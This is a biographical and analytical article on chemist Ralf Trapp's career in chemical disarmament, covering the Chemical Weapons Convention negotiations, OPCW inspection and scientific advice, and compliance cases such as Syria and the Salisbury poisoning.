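# Ralf Trapp: chemist, OPCW official and independent disarmament consultant

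## Toxicology and technical advice to the treaty negotiators, 1978 to 1992

Ralf Trapp is a chemist and toxicologist who has worked on chemical disarmament since the early 1980s. He advised the East German and later the German delegation in the talks that produced the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons. He then spent 13 years at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that implements the treaty, and served as secretary of its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists. He has been an independent consultant since 2006 and has co-edited a legal commentary on the treaty.

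### The treaty and its organisation

Before the CWC, the main international rule on chemical weapons was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of poison gas in war but not its development, production or storage. According to Matoušek in *The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Role of Engineers and Scientists*, about a third of signatories reserved the right to use gas against an enemy who had used it first. Trapp observes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) that such reservations largely reduced the Protocol to a no-first-use treaty. In his chapter of Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), he adds that the wish to be able to retaliate in kind encouraged all the major powers to acquire and improve chemical weapons after the First World War. Italy used gas in Ethiopia from 1935, Japan in China from 1937 and Iraq against Iran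 in the 1980s.

The CWC closed this gap by banning possession. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must destroy their existing stocks, and destroy or convert the plants that made them, under international inspection. The treaty opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997, giving members ten years to complete the destruction. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, which bans biological and toxin weapons, has no inspection system of its own.

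The OPCW has three main organs. The highest is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state sits. It reviews compliance, can restrict a violator's rights and can recommend collective measures against it. The Executive Council, with 41 members, handles compliance from day to day and can ask a state to correct a problem by a set date. The Technical Secretariat is the permanent staff, including the inspectors. It gathers and checks the facts, from which the Council and the Conference draw political conclusions. Either the Council or the Conference can take a grave case to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council. The Conference seeks consensus and votes only if that fails, but the Council decides matters of substance by two thirds of its full membership, because a suspected violation needs a quick response.

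The negotiators also had to define a chemical weapon. They could not rely on toxicity alone, because chlorine and phosgene, which were weapons in the First World War, are now basic materials of the chemical industry. Article II of the treaty therefore treats any toxic chemical, and any precursor (an ingredient for making one), as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and keeps it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, a precursor made for an arms programme counts as a weapon before anyone fills a shell. The rule also covers poisons not yet synthesised, which mattered because, as Trapp's chapter recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union were developing new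 nerve agents during the talks, including the Soviet compounds known as Novichoks.

However, inspectors cannot tell what a chemical is intended for by looking at a storage tank, and they need to know which tanks to check. The treaty therefore has three lists of chemicals, called the Schedules, which determine what states declare and how closely inspectors check it. A chemical on none of these lists can still be a chemical weapon.

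### Leipzig, Stockholm and Geneva

Most public information about Trapp's career comes from short author notes. Two of the fullest are *Ralf Trapp*, a profile at the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in the United States, and *Dr Ralf Trapp Joins ACL* (2014), a post on the blog Arms Control Law welcoming him as a contributor. They agree almost word for word, so they probably come from one text, which Trapp most likely supplied, and should count as one piece of evidence. The catalogue of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has better evidence for the 1980s. It carries author notes for his 1985 and 1987 books, which are consistent with the later accounts.

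Trapp worked in chemical toxicology at the East German Academy of Sciences from 1978 to 1990, at its Institute of Chemical Toxicology in Leipzig according to the catalogue notes. In *The Detoxification and Natural Degradation of Chemical Warfare Agents* (1985), a monograph for SIPRI, he reviewed how these agents break down naturally in the environment after an attack and how soldiers and civil defence workers can remove or neutralise them. He treated combat and cities separately because decontamination raises different practical problems in each, and he identified gaps in knowledge. Estimating how long an attacked area stays dangerous requires this chemistry. It also matters for inspection, because a sample taken some days after a release may contain only the agent's breakdown products.

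Trapp was a technical adviser to the East German delegation at the treaty talks from 1983 to 1989, according to the author note to Krutzsch, Myjer and Trapp's *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Commentary*, as copied by a bookseller. The note in his 2019 paper gives only "during the 1980s". From 1985 to 1987 he was also a guest researcher at SIPRI, in neutral Sweden, while still working as a toxicologist at the East German Academy and advising the delegation. After the Academy, he spent 1991 and 1992 at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), then in Ebenhausen, Bavaria. In 1992 he returned to the talks for their last phase, with the delegation of a united Germany.

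At SIPRI he edited *Chemical Weapon Free Zones?* (1987). In 1985 his own country's ruling party, the Socialist Unity Party of East Germany, had agreed on the outline of such a zone in Central Europe with the Social Democrats, then in opposition in West Germany. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a UN guide to the negotiations, describes the plan. The two German states, Czechoslovakia and perhaps some neighbours would clear their territory of chemical weapons and forbid other states to station them there or move them through. A permanent international commission would investigate suspected violations, on site if necessary. Supporters expected the zone to make a surprise gas attack harder and hoped to test inspection methods there before the worldwide treaty.

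Most Western governments opposed the zone. They argued that it would not reduce anyone's stocks, that armies could quickly bring the weapons back, and that it would raise the same verification problems as a global ban while drawing effort away from the Geneva talks. In the title of his chapter, Trapp described the zone as "a regional precursor for the world-wide ban", which was close to the East German position. But SIPRI describes the verdicts of the book's contributors as strongly contrasting, and Manfred Hamm's essay is titled "Verifying a Trojan horse". The objection that armies could bring the weapons back was probably the hardest for supporters to answer, since only destroying the weapons would prevent it. Consultations between the two German states and Czechoslovakia did not lead to a zone, and the global treaty later required the weapons to be destroyed.

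### Inspecting chemical plants without exposing trade secrets

Technical advisers dealt with the parts of the treaty that diplomats could not settle by bargaining alone. At the Conference on Disarmament (1988), the Geneva forum for the talks, Finland's expert, Dr Rautio, presented the thirteenth in a series of reports on how to take and analyse samples. In *Inspections on Request* (1990), Cooper, Britain's technical adviser, discussed how far an inspection requested by another state should reach. Delegations submitted working papers under their countries' names, and none of Trapp's biographies credits him with a particular clause. His publications do show that, towards the end of the talks, he was most occupied with how to inspect civilian chemical plants without giving away their trade secrets.

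For years the East bloc rejected such inspections. By 1984 it had accepted inspectors at the sites where states would destroy their weapons, but it still refused to let them check that ordinary industry was not making new ones. It dropped this refusal in 1987, and in August of that year the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, even accepted challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another at short notice and the other cannot refuse. Bernauer attributes the change to developments inside the socialist states, so technical advice is unlikely to have been decisive. It mattered more afterwards, when the delegations had agreed to inspect industry and had to work out how.

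Part of the difficulty was scale. Thousands of plants around the world might need monitoring, many of them could switch from peaceful production to warfare agents within a short time, and some pesticide ingredients are also used in weapons. To be sure of a plant, inspectors would want to see equipment and records that its competitors would want to see too. Companies had no experience of such inspections. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, earlier arms control treaties had, with few exceptions, left private industry alone. In October 1987 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90 per cent of American production, endorsed the treaty. It asked for protection of commercial information, opposed any extension of the planned checks on industry and doubted that a foolproof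 routine system was possible.

Sweden had already offered one way to limit the intrusion. It proposed in 1985 to group chemicals by the risk they posed to the treaty, and the negotiators built the three Schedules on this idea:

- Schedule 1 is for the most dangerous substances, with little or no civilian use, under strict limits on production and the closest inspection.
- Schedule 2 is for chemicals that carry a significant risk but also have civilian uses, with lighter checks and no ceiling on output.
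- Schedule 3 is for less dangerous chemicals that industry makes in large or very large amounts, with the lightest checks.

The draft convention exempted most companies from inspection, which was also its weakness. Greco (1991) pointed out in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that it provided for costly and intrusive inspection of a few selected plants and left out most of the industry.

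The draft provided for facility agreements at the plants it did cover. In each agreement, the new organisation and the host state would settle in advance how inspectors would proceed at the site and what information they had to keep confidential. The chemical industry strongly supported these agreements. But they were expensive and, as an awkward side effect, would require the Secretariat to keep detailed information about each plant in its own files.

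West Germany suggested additional inspections at randomly chosen sites to reach the plants outside the system, and Britain suggested a version with quotas. Greco thought random selection was better for industry. A company chosen at random has no reason to feel accused, and several trial inspections had shown that secrets were easiest to protect when plant staff and inspectors cooperated. The European industry federation CEFIC wanted to limit such visits to checking that a plant made no Schedule 1 chemicals, but most Western governments thought this too narrow to be effective. A later Swedish plan would have dropped facility agreements and selected plants by nine types of production process, with the whole plant site open to inspection. It would have covered far more of the industry and kept fewer plant details in the Secretariat's files, but opening the whole site would have made it harder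 to shield the parts that had nothing to do with the treaty.

Challenge inspections raised the same worry more sharply because they could take place anywhere, including on military bases. China and several non-aligned states feared that rivals would use them to gather intelligence or embarrass a government. The remedy under discussion was managed access, which lets the host negotiate how inspectors get their answers without seeing everything. Britain tested one variant, a random selection of places within a site, at four of its military facilities. It concluded that inspectors could do their work even at a site where nuclear weapons were stored.

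These proposals all concerned what inspectors might see. In 1989 France proposed a separate annex on confidentiality to cover what happened to the information afterwards. In the draft that followed, inspectors could collect only what they needed for their task, all staff had to sign a secrecy agreement, and the Director-General, the head of the Secretariat, would investigate and punish breaches. A companion scheme sorted information into four classes, from data that could be made public to data that could never leave the plant. Greco found that the draft was vague about different kinds of breach and barely covered the duties of national authorities. He also saw a danger in too much secrecy. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, had kept its secrets well, but critics now wanted it to be more open, because a treaty does little to create confidence if its results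 stay hidden.

Governments tested these ideas in trial inspections at their own plants and bases. A study by EER Systems Corporation for the US arms control agency analysed more than 40 of these trials. With W. Rehak, Trapp wrote a chapter on the objectives of verification for SIPRI's *Non-production by Industry of Chemical-warfare Agents* (1988), which also reports on an experimental inspection of a multi-purpose plant and a visit to a state-owned chemical works at Schwarzheide in East Germany. He then analysed the trials in *Verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993). Its blurb, reproduced by the bookseller Buscalibre, presents it as the first comprehensive analysis of test inspections in the chemical industry. Trapp described the problems inspectors had met, suggested how to complete the inspection system so that it would run efficiently, and discussed the limits of such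 inspections and ways to meet the industry's concerns.

The treaty adopted something from nearly every proposal. It has three Schedules and a further class of "other chemical production facilities" that inspectors may also visit. Its verification annex provides for facility agreements at the more sensitive plants and for managed access during challenge inspections, which a state cannot refuse. A confidentiality annex provides for a commission to settle disputes, and Article VIII requires the OPCW to verify in the least intrusive manner possible. At an ordinary plant, inspectors only check whether the plant's declaration is accurate and its activities are consistent with the treaty, according to the UK government's guidance to companies (2016). They start with a briefing of at most three hours, in which plant staff can also explain their confidentiality measures, according to the American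 Chemical Society.

Trapp, who was with the German delegation at the end of the talks, recalls in his 2006 chapter that the negotiators settled many of the balances between control and economic interests only then, some in the last few weeks. Greco's worry about too much secrecy persisted after the talks. At a 1998 meeting of the Pugwash movement of scientists, participants noted that the confidentiality rules were there mainly to protect business information and had never been meant to keep chemical weapons themselves secret (Pugwash, *Noordwijk meeting on CWC Implementation*, 1998).

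## Building inspections and scientific advice at the OPCW, 1993 to 2006

The treaty could enter into force only 180 days after 65 states had ratified it, which took until April 1997. In the meantime, the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in The Hague to build the organisation. Trapp went there in 1993 and spent the first four of his 13 years on the Commission's provisional staff, because the OPCW did not yet exist. The biographies at FPRI and Arms Control Law simplify this by saying that he joined the OPCW's Technical Secretariat in 1993.

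Both biographies list his fields as industry verification, verification policy and review, international cooperation, government relations and strategic planning. Several match branches of the provisional secretariat named in the *Final Report of the Preparatory Commission* (1997), so the list probably follows the posts he held. His last field was planning, and the contributors' list in Thakur and Haru gives his post as Senior Planning Officer in the office of the Deputy Director-General.

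According to the author note to his 2019 paper, Trapp helped develop inspection procedures, select and train inspectors, and train the national officials who deal with them.

### Preparing for the first inspection

*Progress in The Hague*, a quarterly review, reported in 1993 that the OPCW would probably need 500 to 800 headquarters staff. The Commission had only 123 posts until the 65th ratification, in October 1996, and 229 after that. It made every decision by consensus and had 162 member states by the end.

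These states had to agree on what equipment inspectors could carry before anyone bought it. By April 1997, the provisional secretariat had bought about 15,000 items and opened a laboratory in Rijswijk, near The Hague. The Commission had also adopted safety rules, a confidentiality policy and tests for the outside laboratories that would analyse samples.

The inspectors themselves came last. A first group of 148 trainees started in January 1997. Each trainee's letter of appointment came with a secrecy agreement, according to an OPCW index of the Commission's papers. The OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) describes five months of training at 24 locations in 14 countries. The OPCW then had 111 inspectors ready to begin:

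- 42 production technologists and industrial chemists
- 29 munitions specialists
- 17 analytical chemists
- 14 production logisticians
- 9 paramedics and medical specialists

Even a well-trained inspector could be barred from some countries, because each member state receives the list of inspectors and may refuse any of them without giving a reason. Many states did so, often because of the inspector's nationality. Two of them relented when the Secretariat warned that they had left it with too few inspectors.

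The Commission's final report also lists more than fifty questions on which it had failed to agree. They include the detailed procedures for challenge inspections, the protection of samples on their way to outside laboratories, and whether "production by synthesis" covers biological processes. The OPCW inherited all of them. Trapp recalls in his chapter in Thakur and Haru that these questions and budget disputes took up much of the member states' annual sessions.

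### A routine industry inspection

Before an industry inspection, a state declares to the OPCW the plants whose chemicals or output fall under the treaty's rules. Once the Secretariat has chosen a plant, the Director-General issues a mandate setting out the visit's aims. The Secretariat notifies the state's National Authority, the office each member must designate for dealing with the OPCW, and the Authority has an hour to acknowledge. The team flies to an agreed point of entry, where officials may check its equipment, and should reach the plant within 12 hours.

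The inspectors check the declaration and look for undeclared Schedule chemicals. Before they leave, they give the host written preliminary findings and a list of any samples or other material they are taking away. The Secretariat tries to send the final report within ten days.

By the end of 2002, the OPCW had carried out 1,327 inspections in 51 states. Inspections of industry made up 38 per cent of the total but only 15 per cent of inspectors' working days, because teams stayed permanently at the plants destroying weapons.

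Many of the problems with inspections in these years arose before the team reached the site. Some hosts refused approved equipment, most often satellite positioning receivers, although they offered other ways to confirm a plant's location. Instruments classified as dangerous goods often arrived too late to use. After receiving notice of an inspection, states sometimes explained that they had declared the plant by mistake or that it had closed.

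Chemical analysis was a more serious weakness. By the end of 2002, inspectors had used the OPCW's own analytical instruments at only one industrial site, in March 2001. Elsewhere they sometimes watched the plant's staff run the analysis, but most inspections involved no analysis. Without it, a team can still check a declaration against equipment and records, but it is less likely to find an undeclared chemical. Sending samples away was also difficult. In one trial, a sample sat at the host country's point of entry for more than 15 months.

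These figures come from the Secretariat's own paper for member states, so its praise for the inspectors' professionalism deserves less weight than the problems it reports.

National officials had to solve many of the problems, so training them was part of the job. They identify the plants to declare, arrange visas and receive the inspection team. At the end of 2002, only 98 of 147 member states had named a point of entry, and only 82 had sent in details of their implementing laws. Almost a quarter had no National Authority. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a manual from India's National Authority (NACWC) for the officers who escort inspectors, gives an idea of what such training covers. It includes specimen notifications and a checklist of activities.

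Trapp thought the gap in national laws was also unfair. He explains in his chapter that states without proper legislation had trouble finding the plants they should declare, and that the OPCW does not routinely inspect undeclared plants. States that had done the least to carry out the treaty could therefore receive fewer inspections than those that had done more.

### Secretary of the Scientific Advisory Board

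The treaty provides for a Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) to help the Director-General advise member states on science and technology. The Preparatory Commission could not agree on the board's terms of reference, and the board first met in 1998. Trapp was its secretary from then until he left in 2006.

The OPCW's *Science Advice, Science Diplomacy and Science Communication* describes how the board worked in 2018. The board had 25 members, who served in a personal capacity for up to two consecutive three-year terms. Governments nominated them and the Director-General appointed them. The Director-General could ask the board a question, and the board also reported on new science before each Review Conference, where member states review the treaty every five years. For a narrow technical question, the board could form a temporary working group with outside experts. The full board had to agree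 on the group's report before it went to the Director-General, who passed it to member states with a response.

None of Trapp's biographies describes what he did as secretary. The secretary of such a board usually prepares its agenda and papers, helps to draft its reports and keeps its members in touch with the staff who will use the advice. This work can affect which questions get attention and how clear the answers are, but the conclusions are the members' own, not Trapp's.

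One recommendation from his time, about the database that inspectors use to identify chemicals, took 17 years to have any effect. The inspectors' portable instrument separates a sample into its components and breaks each one into fragments, and software compares the pattern of fragments with those in the database. To protect trade secrets, the database held only chemicals on the treaty's Schedules, so an inspector could find a listed chemical without learning what else a company was making. At the strictest setting, the software reported only the number of matches.

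This suited routine inspections but not the investigation of an attack. Warfare agents break down, as Trapp had described in his 1985 book, and many of the breakdown products are not on the Schedules. These products can show that an agent was present and sometimes how it was made. In 2000, after a working group studied the OPCW's analytical procedures, the board recommended adding relevant unscheduled chemicals.

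The Secretariat could not do this alone, because member states decide what the database contains. The OPCW noted in 2003 that a restricted library could make results less certain and, in rare cases, produce a false match. Member states approved the change only in October 2017, four years after inspectors had begun to handle samples from real attacks in Syria. The board was asking states to reopen a compromise with industry, and before Syria they had no pressing reason to do so. This, rather than the chemistry, was probably the obstacle. The Secretariat can follow some advice, such as a suggestion to test a new instrument, without member states' approval.

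### IUPAC and the First Review Conference

For the First Review Conference, in 2003, the board sought help from the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the world body that sets chemical names and standards. IUPAC nearly refused, according to *IUPAC and OPCW* by Sydnes (2025), a former member of its executive committee. Claude Eon, the board's chairman, and Tom Inch, another member, had discussed cooperation with IUPAC's leaders in January 2001. When the committee met in March, IUPAC's president, Alan Hayes, unexpectedly opposed taking part. The mood changed when someone asked how it would look if a handpicked group of chemists wrote the report instead. Hayes gave way, and in April he met the OPCW's Director-General to settle the arrangements.

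The result was a workshop in Bergen, Norway, in the summer of 2002, on how scientific developments affected the treaty. IUPAC published the workshop's papers that December. The OPCW's own preparations were slower. Robert Mathews, an Australian defence scientist, explains in Thakur and Haru that a financial crisis, the replacement of the Director-General and the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 delayed them. Member states began to discuss the substance only after October 2002, and they received the final version of the board's report shortly before the conference, which left little time to act on it.

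Arms Control Law mentions Trapp's involvement in IUPAC studies, but not which ones or in what role. As the board's secretary he was well placed to help with the Bergen workshop, and he cites it in his 2006 chapter for two main technical points. The first is that chemists were making and screening so many new compounds that some would inevitably be suitable as weapons. The second is that chemical plants were becoming more versatile, which made it harder for inspectors to tell from the equipment what a plant was for.

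### Trapp's 2006 chapter on the treaty's future

Trapp wrote the chapter as a serving official, with a note that the views were his own. He asks whether the treaty is a relic of the Cold War or a model for other agreements, and argues that it can adapt. It defines chemical weapons broadly and has a simplified procedure for changing technical rules without a full amendment. Canada used this procedure in 1998 for saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 toxin with medical uses. From October 1999, laboratories could receive up to five milligrams for diagnosis without the usual advance notice. Some states resisted even this change for fear of setting a precedent, so the example shows that the procedure works but is little evidence that states would use it for anything contentious.

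Terrorism was the harder problem, because the negotiators had designed the inspection system to catch states producing weapons on a military scale. A plant must declare a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and can be inspected if it makes more than 200. Trapp estimates that terrorists might need only grams of a toxin, kilograms of a nerve agent or a few tonnes of an industrial chemical. He therefore puts much of the burden on national laws and controls, and on local emergency services. He welcomes the First Review Conference's call for two action plans, one to bring the remaining states into the convention and the other to get members to pass the necessary laws.

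He also wanted more inspections of the "other chemical production facilities", which make unlisted chemicals. He estimated that about a tenth of them had equipment and processes that made them highly relevant to the treaty, a rough figure based on public information and a small sample of inspections.

Trapp himself raises the main objection, that once the declared stockpiles are gone, export controls, intelligence, police work and, in the last resort, military force might prevent new weapons as well as the OPCW, or better. He replies that states cannot rely on shifting alliances for their long-term security, or build new machinery each time the threat changes. This is a good argument for keeping an organisation that already has trained staff and a legal mandate. But it does not show that inspectors would find a small group making nerve agent in a rented workshop, and his own figures suggest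 that they would not.

Trapp was too confident about the chemical weapons stockpiles, writing that there was "no doubting the full commitment" of the states concerned to destroying them on time. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both well after the final deadline of 2012.

The Academy of Sciences of Bologna elected Trapp an external member in 2006, the year he left the OPCW, according to the author note on the bookseller Abbey's web page for the legal commentary. That September, the academy hosted a symposium by IUPAC and the OPCW on ethical codes for chemists.

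The same note lists "the preparation and conduct of the two CWC Review Conferences" among his OPCW posts between 1993 and 2006. These dates fit the first conference, but the second met in 2008, so he cannot have helped to run it as a member of staff. He may have done some early planning before he left, or contributed later as a consultant, since the OPCW was one of his clients. If he did contribute, it was most likely through IUPAC's second symposium on science and the treaty, held in Zagreb in April 2007.

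## Judging compliance as an independent consultant since 2006

Since leaving the OPCW, Trapp has worked for many of the bodies that run, finance or study the ban on chemical weapons. The author note in Trapp and Tang's *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (2021) lists the United Nations, the OPCW itself, the European Commission, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Spiez Laboratory (the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats) and academic institutions in Europe and the United States. He has also written for SIPRI again and was legal coordinator of the European Union's first joint action in support of the BWC. He is independent in that nobody employs him full time. But he helped design the OPCW's procedures and has since consulted for it, so his criticism of it probably deserves more weight than his praise.

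His largest works are three commentaries that explain the treaty article by article. He wrote the first two, published in 1994 and 1999, with Walter Krutzsch, a specialist in disarmament law. Oxford University Press published the third in 2014. The Dutch international lawyer Eric Myjer joined them as an editor for that volume, and other specialists contributed chapters. Trapp and Paul Walker wrote the part on destroying chemical weapons, and the three editors wrote about the legal issues that arose when Syria joined the treaty in 2013. A commentary has no legal force, but it is useful where the treaty is vague because it records what the negotiators intended and what member states have done since.

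Most of his shorter work from these years is about how the OPCW establishes whether a state is complying with its obligations, and what it can do if the state is not.

### Two papers from 2012

By 2012 the OPCW expected to shrink. It had spent about three quarters of its verification resources on weapons stockpiles and former weapons plants, and much of that work was coming to an end. In a 2012 article, Trapp expected the number of inspectors to fall well below 100. The article appeared in Vignard, Kelle and colleagues' *Agent of change*, an issue of the journal of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). He disliked the common description of this change as a "shift from disarmament to non-proliferation". He thought the aim was still a world without chemical weapons, which the OPCW now had to preserve as well as create. For that it needed enough experienced people to investigate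 an attack, even if none had happened for years.

Trapp and his co-authors gave the same warning that December in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Policy and Planning Aspects*, a SIPRI paper (Daoudi, Hart and colleagues, 2012). They also noted that public doubts about the completeness of some states' declarations had never led to a formal clarification process at the OPCW. They listed attribution among the subjects that needed expert study and, using Syria as an example, wanted members to agree in advance how to respond to the use of chemical weapons. The sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, came eight months later, before any of this had happened.

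### From a suspicion to the Security Council

In his 2019 report for UNIDIR, Trapp explains how a suspected violation is supposed to lead to a decision, starting with fact-finding. Inspectors cannot directly answer whether a state has broken the treaty, because that is a legal and political question. They need technical questions, such as whether soil from a certain place contains the breakdown products of a nerve agent. Trapp sets three conditions, which go back to the chapter he wrote with Rehak in 1988. The technical finding must bear directly on the legal question, the method must be reproducible with a known margin of error, and there must be accepted criteria for what the result means. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, since two governments can accept the same laboratory result and still disagree about what it proves.

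A state that doubts another's compliance can ask it for clarification, which is due within ten days. It can also ask the Executive Council to obtain clarification, and the Director-General may then appoint a group of experts to examine the evidence. The most drastic option is a challenge inspection, which the host cannot refuse, although it can delay access for up to 120 hours after notification.

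The Council then considers what the inspectors or experts have found. Negotiators had disagreed about whether the Council should judge compliance, since some wanted to leave this to each state. Trapp infers that the Council has the power to judge compliance because it uses voting rather than consensus. The treaty also expressly requires it to consider, after a challenge inspection, whether a violation has occurred.

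A decision on substance needs the votes of two thirds of the Council's 41 members, which means at least 28. Because the rule counts the whole membership, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 14 members can prevent a decision by not supporting it. A challenge inspection, by contrast, goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council, or at least 31 members, vote to stop it, so 11 members can ensure that it proceeds by not voting against it.

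If a state ignores the Council's deadline for correcting a violation, the matter goes to the Conference of the States Parties and, in the most serious cases, to the UN. Within the UN, only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force.

In practice, states avoided the formal parts of this procedure. According to Trapp and Tang, by 2021 none had requested a challenge inspection or a clarification through the Council. The two suggest that states found these steps too politically difficult because either one amounts to an open accusation. The Council worked by consensus for about 15 years and put off whatever it could not agree on.

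Trapp's best example of the cooperative approach is the decision on Russia, the United States and Libya, which were about to miss the final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their stockpiles. After more than a year of talks, member states agreed that the three countries would set new completion dates, report regularly and receive visits from the Council. The word "compliance" appears only twice in the decision, both times in the preamble. Members chose not to amend the treaty, which would have made the delay look normal, and did not threaten sanctions. The 2014 commentary calls the decision exemplary, but Trapp was one of the commentary's editors. The decision did help keep the destruction going. However, the three states were late but wanted to finish. The same approach was much less likely to work with a government that was hiding weapons.

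### Syria and the improvised missions

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, after the Ghouta attack, when Western states were threatening air strikes and Russia and the United States had negotiated a deal to avoid them. The OPCW won the Nobel Peace Prize the following month. In *Peace Prize for OPCW* (2013), an interview with the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Trapp said that inspections "only work, of course, when the other side cooperates". Inspectors could not put pressure on Syria themselves, he said, so if it did not cooperate, Russia, Iran and other countries in the region would have to do so, and the Security Council would have to be united.

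At first these conditions held. A joint OPCW-UN mission, which ran from October 2013 to September 2014, eliminated Syria's declared stockpile. Trapp reviewed the operation for the Director-General in *Lessons Learned from the OPCW Mission in Syria* (2015). His main findings, as he summarises them in 2019, mostly concern management. The Director-General led the work directly and chose his core team for their skills and experience, regardless of rank. The mission kept few people in the country and sent in specialists only when needed, which reduced the danger to staff. It bought unusual equipment through a faster procedure and checked some things remotely, using satellite images and tamper-proof cameras with satellite positioning. It relied on the UN for transport, translation and knowledge of the local situation.

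The mission had to ship Syria's chemicals abroad for destruction, despite the treaty's ban on transfers. Trapp concluded that steady political support had prevented legal challenges, and that members had come to treat the treaty as a "pragmatic regulatory and policy framework" they could adapt to circumstances. This was true in 2013 and 2014, but it depended on an agreement between Russia and the Western powers that did not last.

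New reports of chemical attacks appeared in 2014, along with doubts about Syria's declaration. The OPCW already had strong powers to deal with both. Besides the treaty's own procedures, the Council's 2013 decision on Syria allowed inspections of any further site that a member state named, unless the Director-General thought them unwarranted. The Council could not stop these inspections. No state used these powers. Instead, the Director-General negotiated with the Syrian government to set up two new bodies. The Fact-Finding Mission investigated whether attacks had taken place, and the Declaration Assessment Team looked for gaps in Syria's declaration.

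Trapp understands why members preferred this. They feared the political risks of a formal investigation, and a failed first attempt might have discredited the procedure. But he thinks the flexibility had drawbacks for the OPCW. He quotes a 2018 book chapter in which he, Michael Crowley, Malcolm Dando and Lijun Shang warned that under such arrangements "the standards of proof are not agreed", that the OPCW has to negotiate procedures with the states most involved, and that its conclusions are open to challenge. He also worried that the special missions depended on continuing political goodwill, because voluntary trust funds usually paid for them, and he wanted the regular budget to cover some of the cost. Staffing was another weak point, as he had predicted in 2012, and the OPCW had to relax its limit on length of service and rehire former inspectors.

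The dispute over Douma supports the warning about challenges. After the Fact-Finding Mission reported on the April 2018 attack there, Syria and Russia questioned its choice of witnesses and laboratories, its procedures and the evidence that gas cylinders had fallen from an aircraft. Rules agreed in advance may not have prevented this. In 2015 the Security Council had unanimously created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, with a written mandate to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. The mechanism blamed Syrian forces for some attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia then vetoed its extension, and it expired in November 2017. Agreed standards of proof would have made such criticism harder to sustain, but they could not have stopped a government with a stake in the outcome from rejecting the findings.

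### The Salisbury poisoning

In March 2018 the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia fell ill in Salisbury, England, after exposure to a Novichok nerve agent. Trapp analysed the case that year for the German journal *Sirius* and, more briefly, for Spiez Laboratory's annual report. The agent was not yet on the treaty's Schedules, but it still counted as a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion.

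Trapp was more critical of how Britain handled the matter at the OPCW. Britain could have put formal questions to Russia or asked the Council for a clarification. Instead, Trapp writes, it ran a criminal investigation, asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was and demanded an explanation from Russia outside the treaty's procedure. British officials argued that Russia had either used the agent deliberately or lost control of it, and in both cases had failed to declare part of its weapons programme. Russia denied this. Britain never brought the undeclared programme to the OPCW as a formal compliance case, and the OPCW never reached a formal conclusion about Russia.

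The criticism is fair as a matter of law, because a formal request would have set a deadline and could have led to a Council decision. But a later case suggests that Britain lost little by not making one. In October 2021, 45 states used the formal procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Russia responded two days later with its own view of the incident and questions for the Technical Secretariat and four European governments.

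The case also exposed a limit in the treaty's design. Trapp and Tang recall that the negotiators were thinking of "militarily significant quantities" and hardly discussed assassinations, which they left to national criminal law. Member states responded in November 2019 by adding several groups of toxic chemicals, including Novichoks, to Schedule 1. The change makes the agents harder to produce legally but does little to help investigators identify a poisoner.

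### The 2018 decision on attribution

After the Joint Investigative Mechanism ended, Britain called for a special session of the Conference, which met in June 2018. The Conference instructed the Technical Secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria and to share its evidence with UN investigators. It also allowed the Secretariat to help any state find the perpetrators of an attack on its own territory, if the state asked. The Director-General set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do the work in Syria.

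The decision passed by 82 votes to 24, with 152 states attending. The Conference needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count, so 71 of the 106 votes would have been enough. Under the Council's rule, which requires two thirds of the full membership, the decision would have needed 129 of 193 votes and would have failed. It is binding, but the large number of states that did not vote for it helps to explain why the dispute continued.

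Opponents argued that the Conference had in effect amended the treaty. A single negative vote defeats a formal amendment, so Russia could have stopped one. Trapp cites as an example of this opposition a draft decision by China and Russia, which the Conference rejected by 82 votes to 30 in November 2018. Cuba wanted the OPCW to remain a purely technical body and thought the UN should handle grave violations. India feared that the Secretariat and its Director-General were gaining powers that would upset the treaty's balance. Some states, according to Trapp and Tang, simply wanted to protect Syria.

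Trapp and Tang reply that the Conference followed its own rules, and that any state that disagrees can start a formal dispute. The negotiators had provided for voting without vetoes so that no state could block action against a violator. The new team gathers facts but cannot convict anyone or declare a state in breach of the treaty. The Council and the Conference decide what follows from those facts.

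This answers the complaint about procedure better than the one about substance, because a vote can follow the rules and still exceed the Conference's powers. Trapp's 2019 report contains a stronger argument in its annex, where he notes that the treaty's procedure for investigating an attack already lets inspectors collect information about where the weapons came from. Finding out who used them is a further step, but not a very large one. The case for a permanent mechanism to investigate attacks anywhere is weaker.

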